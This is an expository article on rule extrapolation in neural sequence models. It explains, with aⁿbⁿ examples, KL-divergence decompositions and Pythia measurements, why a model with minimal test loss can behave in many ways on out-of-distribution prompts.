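# Rule extrapolation in neural sequence models: why minimal test loss does not determine behaviour on out-of-distribution prompts

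## What is rule extrapolation?

Rule extrapolation is a kind of generalisation in neural networks that predict sequences. A network trained on strings that all obey two rules shows it if, given the beginning of a string that already breaks one rule, it finishes the string in a way that still obeys the other. The term comes from 2024 research on language models, though the experiments behind it mostly use strings of two or three different symbols. With strings this simple, researchers can work out exactly which answers the training data determine and which they leave open.

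### Next-token prediction and test loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in most of the experiments here, single letters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input, and repeats with the longer input until it picks a special end marker (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Models that generate text from left to right in this way are called autoregressive. The tokens at the start are the prompt, and the tokens that the model adds are the completion. The same model can complete a prompt differently depending on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

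*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) defines an autoregressive model more exactly, as a collection of next-token distributions, one for every string below a set maximum length, including strings that never occur in the training data. A neural network computes all these distributions from one shared set of parameters and returns a distribution for any string.

The next-token distributions also fix the probability of a whole sequence, through the chain rule of probability. For three tokens it reads

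p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

and longer sequences add one factor per token. Suppose a source emits ab, aabb and aaabbb, each with probability 1/3. Every string starts with a, so the first factor for aabb is 1. After a, a second a follows in two of the three strings, which gives 2/3. After aa, a b follows in one of the two strings still possible, which gives 1/2. The remaining b and the end marker are then certain, and the product is 1/3, as it should be.

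Training by maximum likelihood adjusts a network's parameters to make the training sequences as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which the chain rule turns into a sum with one term for each token. The training loss is this quantity averaged over the training sequences, and the test loss is the same average over fresh sequences from the same source. (Many programs report the loss per token instead of per sequence, which only rescales it.) A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so a low test loss is better evidence that it has captured the source itself, which is what statisticians ordinarily mean by generalisation.

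Test loss has a floor. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the identity for language models, with P for the true distribution over sequences and Q for the model's:

test loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, the average of −log P(x), and measures how unpredictable the source is. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all sequences x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence.

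In the example with three strings, the entropy is log 3, about 1.10. A model that wrongly adds aaaabbbb and spreads its probability evenly over the four strings has a test loss of log 4, about 1.39. The excess of 0.29 is the KL divergence. Each term in the divergence is weighted by P(x), so a sequence that the source never produces adds nothing to the sum, and most of the difficulty with rule extrapolation follows from that.

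### The language aⁿbⁿ and its two rules

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Programming languages are a familiar example, since a string either is a valid program or is not. Natural language has no such exact boundary, and Aboulalaâ remarks that an ungrammatical sentence has a small probability rather than zero. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) say they use formal languages to avoid this kind of vagueness, because in complex real-world data it is hard even to define what lies outside the training distribution. They follow Noam Chomsky's 1956 classification, which sorts formal languages by increasing complexity into regular, context-free, context-sensitive and recursively enumerable.

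The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the language of strings with n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. It is context-free but not regular, because a program that checks such strings must count the a's, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every n. To generate training data, researchers assign a probability to each n and draw strings from the resulting distribution. The support of that distribution is the set of strings with non-zero probability.

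Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe aⁿbⁿ as the conjunction of two rules:

- R1: the string has as many a's as b's.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

Only strings of the form aⁿbⁿ satisfy both R1 and R2. Each rule alone allows many others, such as abba and baba for R1 and aaab and abbb for R2.

For the prompt aab, appending b gives aabb, and no other completion stays within the language. The prompt bbaab already has an a after a b, so no completion can satisfy R2. A completion can still satisfy R1, because the prompt has three b's and two a's, and appending one a gives bbaaba. A model that completes the prompt this way has extrapolated R1. Longer completions such as bbaabbaa also count, but stopping immediately doesn't, since it leaves the string unbalanced. Every prompt has some completion that obeys R1, because any string can be balanced by appending more of the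 scarcer letter.

| Prompt | Completion within aⁿbⁿ | Shortest completion that obeys R1 |
|---|---|---|
| aab | b, giving aabb | b, giving aabb |
| abaa | none | bb, giving abaabb |
| bbaab | none | a, giving bbaaba |
| abbb | none | aa, giving abbbaa |

A prompt that the training distribution can produce, such as aab, is in-distribution. The other three prompts in the table have probability zero under that distribution, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD).

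OOD prompts far outnumber those that can be completed within aⁿbⁿ. Both groups of researchers test their networks on all 256 strings of length 8. Only five of these can be completed within the language: a⁸, a⁷b, a⁶b², a⁵b³ and a⁴b⁴, the last of which is already complete. Of the other 251, 247 violate R2 because an a follows a b. The remaining four, a³b⁵, a²b⁶, ab⁷ and b⁸, satisfy R2 but contain too many b's, so any completion must break one of the two rules. Mészáros and colleagues use a shorter prompt of this type, abbb, as an example of an OOD prompt, although they describe such prompts in general as ones that violate R2. The imbalance grows quickly with length, and at length 20 only 11 of the 1,048,576 possible prompts can be completed within the language.

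An informal note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, describes the situation in terms of a program with a written contract. The program must return a completion that satisfies both rules whenever one exists. Given aab, a correct program returns b. No completion of bbaab satisfies both rules, so a program that prints gibberish or never halts on that input still meets the contract.

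### Interpolation, saturation and inductive bias

A large neural network usually has more parameters than its training data can determine. In what theorists call the interpolation regime, the network fits its training data almost perfectly, and many different parameter settings do so equally well. The training loss alone then cannot distinguish a setting that will do well on new data from one that has only memorised examples. The test loss is usually low in this regime too, and much recent theory tries to explain why.

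Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, introduced the term saturation regime for the case where the test loss is minimal, meaning that the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones and the loss equals the entropy. They worked mainly with models that fill in a masked token from the text on both sides of it, and found that models with practically the same minimal loss could still differ in how well they worked for other tasks. Reizinger and colleagues extended the term to the behaviour of autoregressive models on OOD prompts. Because all models in the saturation regime have the same test loss, researchers have to compare them on some other property.

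It is less clear how close large language models are to this regime. Reizinger and colleagues write that they often operate at a near-optimal loss, while Liu and colleagues judged it computationally very hard to reach saturation on real large-scale data. Nobody knows the entropy of web text, so we can't directly measure how far a model's loss is from the minimum. In a toy language, the researcher chooses the probabilities, so the entropy can be calculated. The language aⁿbⁿ also has only 128 strings up to length 256, so Mészáros and colleagues could put all of them in the training set.

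If several models share the lowest possible loss, something besides the data must determine which of them a training run produces. This is called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. In a neural network, this bias can come from the architecture, the initial values of the parameters or the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step. It can arise without anyone intending it. Reizinger and colleagues mention deep matrix factorisation, in which a network represents one matrix as a product of several others. In that setting, gradient descent, the usual optimiser, tends towards matrices of low rank, whose rows are combinations of a few basic patterns, even without an explicit penalty on rank.

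Shared parameters are one way such a bias affects prompts that did not appear in training. A network turns each context into a list of numbers, and Aboulalaâ explains that contexts with similar continuations end up with similar lists, so what the network learns in one context carries over to others. A look-up table would have an empty row for bbaab, but a network still makes a prediction, based on which training strings it treats as similar to bbaab, and the data do not determine which strings those are.

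### Where the term comes from

Reizinger and colleagues posed the question in a position paper arguing that good test loss does not explain the most interesting abilities of language models. They asked whether a network trained on aⁿbⁿ would still follow R1 after a prompt such as abaa, and called this rule extrapolation. In one small experiment, a Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, followed R1 in fewer than half of the cases, though far more often than chance. Later in 2024, Mészáros and colleagues, largely the same group, tested the question more generally with six formal languages and five architectures. Their definition applies to any language that is a conjunction of rules: the prompt violates at least one rule, and the model succeeds if the completed string satisfies the rules that the prompt did not violate. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality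 in Chess Transformers* (2025) credits Mészáros and colleagues with coining the term, but it already appears in the position paper.

Mészáros and colleagues class rule extrapolation as a special case of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Tests of that ability usually check whether a model that knows the parts can handle the whole. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of a model that knows the words "black" and "cat" and so can understand "black cat". Rule extrapolation tests the reverse, whether a network trained only on strings that satisfy both rules, R1 and R2, can still follow one when the other is broken. Mészáros and colleagues call this direction less straightforward, which makes sense because no training string satisfies R1 without R2.

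Mészáros and colleagues also concede that a language may split into rules in several equivalent ways. For example, R1 could be replaced by the rule that the number of b's equals the length of the opening run of a's. Together with R2, this rule defines exactly the same language, but it disagrees with R1 about the prompt abaa. Under R1 the prompt needs two more b's, whereas under the substitute rule it is already complete, because it opens with one a and contains one b. A network that stops at once follows a rule that fits every training string, but the test counts this as a failure. A score for rule extrapolation therefore measures agreement with the particular rule that the experimenters chose. Mészáros and colleagues say that they studied the behaviour because it appears rational, or at least desirable, and admit that they had no normative reason for calling it so.

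## Why does the lowest possible test loss leave some behaviour open?

A model with the lowest possible test loss must match the training distribution after every prompt that the distribution can produce. After any other prompt, its predictions can be anything without changing the loss. We can see why by splitting the KL divergence, the only part of the test loss that depends on the model, into one term for each point at which the model predicts a token.

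### The divergence, prefix by prefix

A prefix is any opening stretch of a sequence, so every prompt is a prefix. By the chain rule of probability, P(x) and Q(x) are both products with one factor per token, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log( P(x) / Q(x) ) = Σₜ log( P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over sequences from the true distribution P. The term for position t involves only the first t tokens, so whatever comes later averages out. Now hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token alone. By definition, this gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. An average over prefixes remains:

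KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ]

where E is the average over prefixes that P produces. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out the same steps for any two autoregressive models. An equivalent form is easier to read. Let s run over all prefixes, and let P(s) be the probability that a sequence from the source begins with s:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₛ P(s) · KL( P(· | s) ‖ Q(· | s) )

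Each prefix thus contributes the model's error after that prefix, multiplied by how often the source produces it. In the earlier example, the source emits ab, aabb and aaabbb with equal probability, while the model wrongly spreads its probability over those three strings and aaaabbbb. The two distributions differ only after the prefixes below.

| Prefix s | P(s) | Source's next token | Model's next token | Error after s | Contribution |
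|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | a 2/3, b 1/3 | a 3/4, b 1/4 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| aa | 2/3 | a 1/2, b 1/2 | a 2/3, b 1/3 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| aaa | 1/3 | b 1 | a 1/2, b 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.231 |
| aaaa | 0 | none | b 1 | none | 0 |

The contributions add up to log(4/3), the same 0.29 as before. Most of this comes from the prefix aaa, where the source always emits b next but the model emits a with probability 1/2. After aaaa the model continues with bbbb, but it could continue with anything without changing this total, because the source never emits four a's in a row.

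None of the terms can be negative, so the divergence is zero only if every term is zero. This requires the model's next-token distribution to equal the source's after every prefix with P(s) > 0, but places no constraint on it after prefixes with P(s) = 0. Since bbaab has probability zero, so does every longer sequence that begins with it. Zero divergence therefore leaves the model's whole completion of bbaab unconstrained, not just the next token.

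A low loss strongly constrains what a model does on prefixes that do occur. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that take a prefix and the k tokens after it and are meant to distinguish the model's continuation from the real one. A test's advantage is the difference between its average verdicts on the two. For texts of n tokens, the advantage is at most the square root of (k/2n) · KL(P ‖ Q), so at zero divergence no such test can distinguish them, including any test that checks whether the continuation follows the rules. But the prefixes in this average come from P, so a model can pass every such test whatever it does after bbaab.

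The same holds for how confident a model is. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that if a network's last step is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, the average entropy of its next-token distributions equals its training loss once training has settled at a point where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the loss. A network that can't fit its data therefore ends up too uncertain on average. Both quantities are averages over the training data, so the equality can hold whether the network is certain or completely undecided after bbaab.

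### Why the source has no answer either

The model's answer to bbaab cannot be judged right or wrong by comparison with the source, because the source's probability of an a after bbaab is undefined. It equals the probability of the prefix bbaaba divided by the probability of the prefix bbaab, which is 0/0. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) states the convention used in textbook proofs of the chain rule for KL divergence. Under this convention, one may choose conditional distributions on events of probability zero arbitrarily, because the average runs only over events with positive probability.

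An appendix by Mészáros and colleagues gives about the smallest possible example. A source produces two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the first is always 1. Two models match the source on the first token and on what follows a 1. After a 0, one model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Each model's probability for a pair is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first, and the first factor is zero for any pair that starts with 0. The two models therefore assign the same probability to all four pairs, although they give opposite answers to the prompt 0.

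A list of next-token distributions, one for each prefix, thus determines the probability of every complete sequence, but the sequence probabilities determine a next-token distribution only where the prefix has positive probability. Cao and Vempala treat the two descriptions as interchangeable, but their formula for recovering the next-token probabilities divides by the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix, and that total is zero for bbaab. This doesn't affect their theorem, which only averages over prefixes from the source.

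For aⁿbⁿ, there are 251 OOD prompts of length 8. Suppose a model always makes the same choice after a given prompt, either to write a, to write b or to stop. Even with this restriction, there are 3²⁵¹ ways to choose, more than 10¹¹⁹, and they all give the same test loss.

Sometimes an out-of-distribution prompt has a definite continuation that the training data doesn't determine. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, Bob owns a language model that generates the training sequences. Charlie overwrites part of a sequence, turning it into one that Bob's model would never produce, and asks Alice how the model will continue it. The question has a definite answer because Bob's model has a next-token distribution for every string. But Alice can't work out the answer from Bob's sequences, however many she collects, so she has to assume something about what kind of model Bob is likely to own.

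### Two programs with the same loss

Two short programs for completing aⁿbⁿ show how differently two models with the lowest possible test loss can behave. We assume that every n has nonzero probability, so any run of a's is a possible prompt.

- Program A keeps track of the difference between the number of a's and the number of b's. It adds whichever letter is short until the two are equal, and then stops.
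- Program B only ever adds b's. It adds them until there are at least as many b's as a's, and then stops.

As they stand, both programs turn the prompt aa into aabb, whereas the source sometimes adds more a's first. They become full autoregressive models if both use the source's next-token probabilities while the text contains only a's, and switch to their own methods once it contains a b. The prompts with a b that aⁿbⁿ allows, such as aaab, have no more b's than a's and no a after a b. On every such prompt, A and B add the missing b's and stop, as the source does. They match the source after every prefix it can produce, so both have a KL divergence of zero and the lowest possible test loss.

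| Prompt | Can the source produce it? | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaab | yes | adds bb | adds bb |
| abaa | no | adds bb | adds bb |
| bbaab | no | adds a | stops at once |
| abbb | no | adds aa | stops at once |

On bbaab, program A gives bbaaba, which obeys R1. The prompt has three b's and two a's, so program B adds nothing and breaks R1. But on abaa, both programs add bb and obey R1, so a researcher who tried only this prompt would wrongly conclude that B had learned to balance the letters.

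Of the 251 prompts of length 8 outside the language, programs A and B disagree on exactly the 93 that contain more b's than a's. Program A obeys R1 on all 251, and program B on 158, or 63 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues calculate that a model that picks every token at random would obey R1 in about 15 per cent of cases. A model can therefore score far above chance on this test without ever adding an a to balance the string.

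Infinitely many other models have the same test loss as A and B. On out-of-distribution prompts, a model could follow A's method with probability 0.3 and B's with probability 0.7, or it could follow A on prompts that begin with a and write b's forever on the rest. Preferring A requires a further reason, such as a preference for short programs, and it isn't obvious that this would favour A, since B is hardly longer.

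### A contract whose precondition fails

The contract in *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language* has an exact form. Ferenc Huszár, one of the senior authors of the rule-extrapolation paper, writes it for a method f that takes a string x and returns a string y. It has a precondition, which the method may take for granted about its input, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes:

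- Precondition: some string z exists such that x followed by z obeys both R1 and R2.
- Postconditions: x followed by y obeys R1, and x followed by y obeys R2.

It also requires f to halt whenever the precondition holds. Huszár then rewrites the contract as a single logical statement: for every x, if a suitable z exists, then f halts on x and its output makes both rules true. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so A and B both satisfy the contract on bbaab, where no suitable z exists. In Huszár's words, "the implementation is not identifiable from the contract".

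The comparison is inexact in one respect, because the test loss is stricter than the contract on in-distribution prompts. The contract allows any valid completion, so after aa a program may return either bb or abbb, whereas the test loss also determines how often a model should produce each. Neither constrains the output on bbaab.

A careful programmer would start the method with a check that rejects invalid input. An autoregressive network has no such check, because it computes a next-token distribution for any string. Someone who wants A's behaviour could add a clause to the contract that requires a completion obeying R1 when no completion obeys both rules. Program A meets this longer contract, but B does not. The test for rule extrapolation in effect applies that clause, but the training data does not contain it.

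### When does the data distribution fix the model?

Reizinger and colleagues call this gap functional non-identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of the data uniquely determines it. Neural networks are often non-identifiable in a harmless way, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. In functional non-identifiability, models with the same minimal test loss can produce different outputs on out-of-distribution prompts.

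An autoregressive model is identifiable only if every finite prefix has non-zero probability. Every term in the sum over prefixes then has a positive weight, so a divergence of zero means the model equals the source everywhere. If a single prefix has probability zero, two models can differ only in their predictions after that prefix and still have the same loss. The condition applies to prefixes, not complete strings. For example, the string aab isn't in aⁿbⁿ, but it has positive probability as a prefix because aabb begins with it.

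None of the six formal languages that Mészáros and colleagues use meets the condition, and they chose them that way. In each of them an opening stretch can break R2 beyond repair, for instance by starting with a closing parenthesis in a language of matched brackets. Suppose instead that we drop R2 and train on all strings with equally many a's and b's, giving each of them some probability. Then any prefix can occur, including bbaab, and a model with minimal test loss must continue it as the source does. But bbaab no longer breaks any rule of the language, so a good completion only shows that the model has fitted its data. Prompts that can test rule extrapolation exist only where the condition fails. (A source that gives such prompts a tiny probability meets it formally, though how much that helps in practice is another matter.)

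More data from the source can settle how often it continues aa with a third a, but not how a model will continue bbaab, which the source never produces. As the sample grows, the average loss on it approaches the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence, and bbaab has weight zero in that sum. The networks of Mészáros and colleagues had already seen every string in the training language up to length 256, so a larger sample of those lengths would only have repeated them. New information about bbaab would have to come from strings that begin with it, and adding those would change the training language.

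The one exception is a source that can be queried. In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model, which is a network that returns a distribution after any prefix, including bbaab. Zucchet and Linderman point out that in ordinary pretraining the teacher is only implicit, as the distribution that the text was sampled from. We have only samples from that distribution, so we can't query it on bbaab.

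They also separate the direction of the divergence from the choice of which model generates the text. Usual training minimises KL(P ‖ Q) on prefixes from the teacher, while the reverse, KL(Q ‖ P), takes prefixes from the student. The reverse doesn't reach more prompts at the optimum, because both objectives have the same optimum, where the student equals the teacher, and the student then no longer produces any prefix that the teacher wouldn't.

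*Nothing from Something* (2026) describes four Transformers trained on arithmetic problems without zero, where the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of some answers. Each was trained for 50,000 steps with 64 problems per step. Accuracy on new problems without zero levelled off, while accuracy on problems containing zero showed no sign of improving in any of the four, including one first trained on ordinary web text. This result is consistent with the argument above but doesn't test it, because correct handling of zero would have been equally consistent. It does show that training doesn't always produce the answer people consider natural.

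### Two objections

The mathematical facts here are well known, as Reizinger and colleagues agree. Conditional probabilities on impossible events are undefined, and the chain rule for KL divergence is a standard exercise. Reizinger and colleagues argue that these facts have consequences for language models, because models with equal or nearly equal test loss can differ in three abilities: rule extrapolation, learning a task from examples in the prompt, and adapting to further training.

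The objection is fair as far as the mathematics goes. I think the reply to it lies in how people use these models.

A conditional probability is undefined when the event being conditioned on cannot happen. This makes no difference in most of statistics, because nobody conditions on such events. But someone using a sequence model does so whenever they type a prompt that the training source could never have produced. This is an ordinary use of the model, and the model still returns an answer.

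A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a trained network also gives bbaab a positive probability and has a well-defined next-token distribution after it. The test loss still leaves that distribution open, because the weights in the sum come from the source P, which gives bbaab probability zero, and not from the network's distribution Q. Arnon and colleagues note that the KL divergence is infinite if the source can produce a sequence to which the model gives probability zero. The softmax rules out that case, but it doesn't restrict what the network predicts after bbaab.

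Because of the softmax, a network can approach the minimum on aⁿbⁿ but never reach it. After aab the source writes b with probability 1, but a softmax with finite scores always gives the other tokens some probability, so some goes to strings outside the language. Suppose that a fraction δ goes to those strings and that the network keeps the strings of the language in the right proportions. Each string of the language then has 1 − δ times its true probability, and the KL divergence is −log(1 − δ), which is roughly δ when δ is small. The model with four strings, for example, has δ = 1/4 and a divergence of log(4/3).

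This formula depends only on how much probability leaks. If the model moved the leaked quarter of its probability from aaaabbbb to bbaaba (program A's completion of bbaab) or to bbaab itself (where program B would stop), its test loss would still be log 4.

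## Does the gap close if every prompt has some small probability?

The argument from zero probability may not apply to web text. The web contains typos, half-finished code and deliberate nonsense, so a source that produces web text plausibly gives almost every string some probability, however small. The model is then identifiable, meaning that only one set of next-token distributions reaches the minimum test loss. Reizinger and colleagues concede this, but reply that real models only come close to the minimum, and that models very close to it can still behave quite differently after rare prompts.

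A unique minimum also doesn't guarantee that the model follows R1, because a model that reaches it matches how the source continues each prompt. Someone who typed bbaab by accident could type anything next, whether or not it fits R1.

### The price of a difference after rare prompts

Suppose that a model Q matches the source P except after certain rare prompts, none of which is the opening of another. Let s be the probability that a sequence from the source begins with one of them, and let D be the average divergence between the source's completions and the model's after these prompts. Every other term in the sum over prefixes is zero, which leaves

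KL(P ‖ Q) = s · D

If one in a billion sequences begins with one of these prompts, and the completions diverge by 10 nats, the model's test loss exceeds the minimum by 10⁻⁹ × 10 = 10⁻⁸ nats. (A nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Ten nats is a large divergence. If the source always continues bbaab with an a, a model that diverges by 10 nats on this token gives it a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, and could behave almost exactly like program B, which stops at once.

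The two models would rarely differ in measured test loss. A test set of a million sequences has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none of these prompts, and then the two measured losses are exactly the same. A training set of a billion sequences would contain one of these prompts on average.

To guarantee from the loss alone that D is below 0.1 nats, a developer would have to know that the loss is within 10⁻¹⁰ nats of the minimum. Larger errors add little more to the loss, because D grows only with the logarithm of the error. Making the right token another thousand times less likely adds 6.9 nats to D but only 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the loss.

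Guarantees based on a low loss have the same limitation. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the loss over recurrent networks of slightly different sizes yields, with probability at least 0.9, a model that no test of bounded size can distinguish from the source with an advantage above a chosen threshold. A test that catches every bad completion after the rare prompts has an advantage of at most s, the probability of meeting such a prompt. To exclude the fault, the threshold would have to be below 10⁻⁹. The network size that their theorem requires grows with the inverse fourth power of the threshold, so a threshold of 10⁻⁹ contributes a factor of 10³⁶. Smaller networks might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

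### What ε-non-identifiable means

Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution p ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks the property although KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε. A property is any yes-or-no fact about a distribution, such as whether a is the most probable token after bbaab. Unlike in the zero-probability case, the minimum can be unique, because only a distribution near the minimum has to lack the property.

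The formal definition in their appendix is easy to satisfy because it requires only one such pair of distributions. Suppose p gives two answers probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and q reverses them. They rank different answers first, but the divergence is only 8 × 10⁻⁶ nats, even if the prompt is common. Near-ties like this are of little interest compared with cases where p clearly prefers one answer and the divergence is small only because the prompt is rare.

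### In-context learning and hidden Markov models

Reizinger and colleagues build such a case from in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In an example from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

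Xie and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how documents arise. A hidden Markov model moves at random through hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token at each step. Each document has a concept, which sets the probabilities of moving between states. In a biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. The source draws a concept and generates a document from it, so its overall distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

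The prompt joins independent examples with a special delimiter token. In a biography, "German" would be followed by an occupation, not by "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable but not impossible. A model that fits the source exactly weighs each concept by how well it explains the prompt. Xie and colleagues prove that if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins take away, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, so with enough examples the model's top answer is the right one.

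### A model that fails after long prompts

Reizinger and colleagues show that a model close to this source can still answer some prompts wrongly. For every ε > 0 there is an n₁ such that, for each n ≥ n₁, some distribution qₙ satisfies KL(p ‖ qₙ) ≤ ε but ranks a wrong answer first after a prompt with n examples.

Their construction copies p everywhere except for the final answer after strings shaped like such a prompt, with a delimiter after each of n examples of equal length. Let a₁ be the probability that p gives to its first choice for that answer, and a₂ the probability it gives to the runner-up. The altered model qₙ gives the first choice (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and the runner-up (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is a small positive number. If p gives 0.90 to "Polish" and 0.06 to "French", and δ is 0.02, then qₙ gives them 0.47 and 0.49, so the answer under greedy decoding changes from "Polish" to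 "French".

At worst the first choice loses about half its probability. For small δ, the logarithm of the ratio between the old and the new probability is therefore at most log(2/(1 − δ)). Prompts of this shape are also rare, because the hidden chain has to be in a delimiter state at n fixed positions. Xie and colleagues assume that the chance of moving into a delimiter state is below a constant c₂ at every step, for every concept except the prompt's own. The probability of the whole pattern is then at most c₂ⁿ, and multiplying the two bounds gives

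KL(p ‖ qₙ) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) · c₂ⁿ

With c₂ = 0.5 and 20 examples, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats. With ten examples it is about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

The proof has two loose steps, both easy to repair. First, the constant c₂ doesn't cover the prompt's own concept, which Reizinger and colleagues drop because a single point has no weight in a continuous distribution over concepts. With finitely many concepts, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, it does have weight. But Xie and colleagues also assume that, under this concept, every hidden state can follow every other with at least some fixed probability. The chain therefore always has a chance of avoiding the delimiter, and the probability of the pattern still falls exponentially, though perhaps more slowly. Second, the proof's final value of δ can leave the first choice with no probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Any small fixed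 δ avoids this.

The dependence of qₙ on n matters more. Reizinger and colleagues overstate when they say that q₂₀ has no in-context learning, because it still answers correctly after 19 examples and their definition concerns the limit of many examples. However, a single model that errs after every prompt with 20 or more examples has only slightly higher loss than q₂₀. Adding the bounds for 20, 21, 22 and so on gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ nats when c₂ = 0.5. If the errors start at the first example, the same sum is about 0.7 nats, which no longer guarantees a small loss.

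Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning survives imperfect pretraining, but they assume that after every prefix the model's probability for each next token is within a small margin of the source's. Their result doesn't cover q₂₀ in the example above, which is wrong about "Polish" by 0.43 despite its tiny divergence. A learner can't check this assumption on prompts that its data don't contain. It needs to know that the source belongs to a restricted family, in which the common strings also determine the next-token probabilities after the rare ones.

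### Would training find such a model?

The proposition shows only that such models exist. A network that implemented q₂₀ would have to recognise prompts with exactly 20 examples and change its answer only on those, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would produce such a network. Reizinger and colleagues point out that in-context learning appears even in small Transformers whose loss is only near the minimum, and attribute this to inductive biases. They leave open how many adversarial training examples it would take to suppress in-context learning.

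Xie and colleagues trained networks on about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five concepts. Their results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples in the prompt, are averages over five training runs. The LSTM in the table is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
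| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point to the two larger Transformers, which have the same loss but different accuracy. That gap is weak evidence, since the 95 per cent intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens the 12-layer network is slightly ahead. More strikingly, the LSTM has a slightly worse loss than the larger Transformers but is 11 points more accurate than the best of them, perhaps, as Xie and colleagues suggest, because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. None of these networks behaves like q₂₀, since all learn from the examples to some extent. The table also doesn't show what happens within 10⁻⁶ nats of the minimum, because it gives losses to only two decimal places.

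### How far apart are real language models?

The figures above can be compared with the divergence between language models that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated this divergence for Pythia, a family of openly released models, from differences in the log-probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. Between versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different seeds, it was about 0.1 bits per byte. For a text of average length, this is 97 bits, or 67 nats, about a hundred million times the bound for q₂₀.

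They left out two seeds whose training loss had spiked, so the figure describes runs without such spikes. For reference, they estimate the entropy of the texts at roughly 0.71 bits per byte from the lowest average loss of any model in their collection, though the true entropy could be lower. The table gives several of their figures converted to nats per text.

| Difference | KL divergence (nats) |
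|---|---|
| 10-nat error after prompts with total probability 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000001 |
| q₂₀ with c₂ = 0.5 | at most 0.0000007 |
| Same Pythia model, 1,000 steps apart late in training | about 7 to 34 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | about 67 |
| Various models before and after 8-bit quantisation (median) | about 300 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B | about 1,100 |

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The figures for real models measure the distance between two models, whereas the first two rows measure the distance from a source, and that distance is unknown for Pythia. Still, if two models had both matched the distribution of web text to within a millionth of a nat, they would give ordinary texts almost identical probabilities, and these models don't. The differences in the first two rows are far smaller than any that current training controls.

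Models trained from different seeds also differ more on some tokens than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, calculated the divergence token by token for Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters. In a sample of tokens ranked by divergence, those in the middle had values of about 0.41, while the ten highest ranged from 1.3 to 2.9. By the end of training, the models made similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words such as "the". For infrequent tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, when all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions diverged sharply even as the loss kept falling, so models can get closer to the source while becoming less alike.

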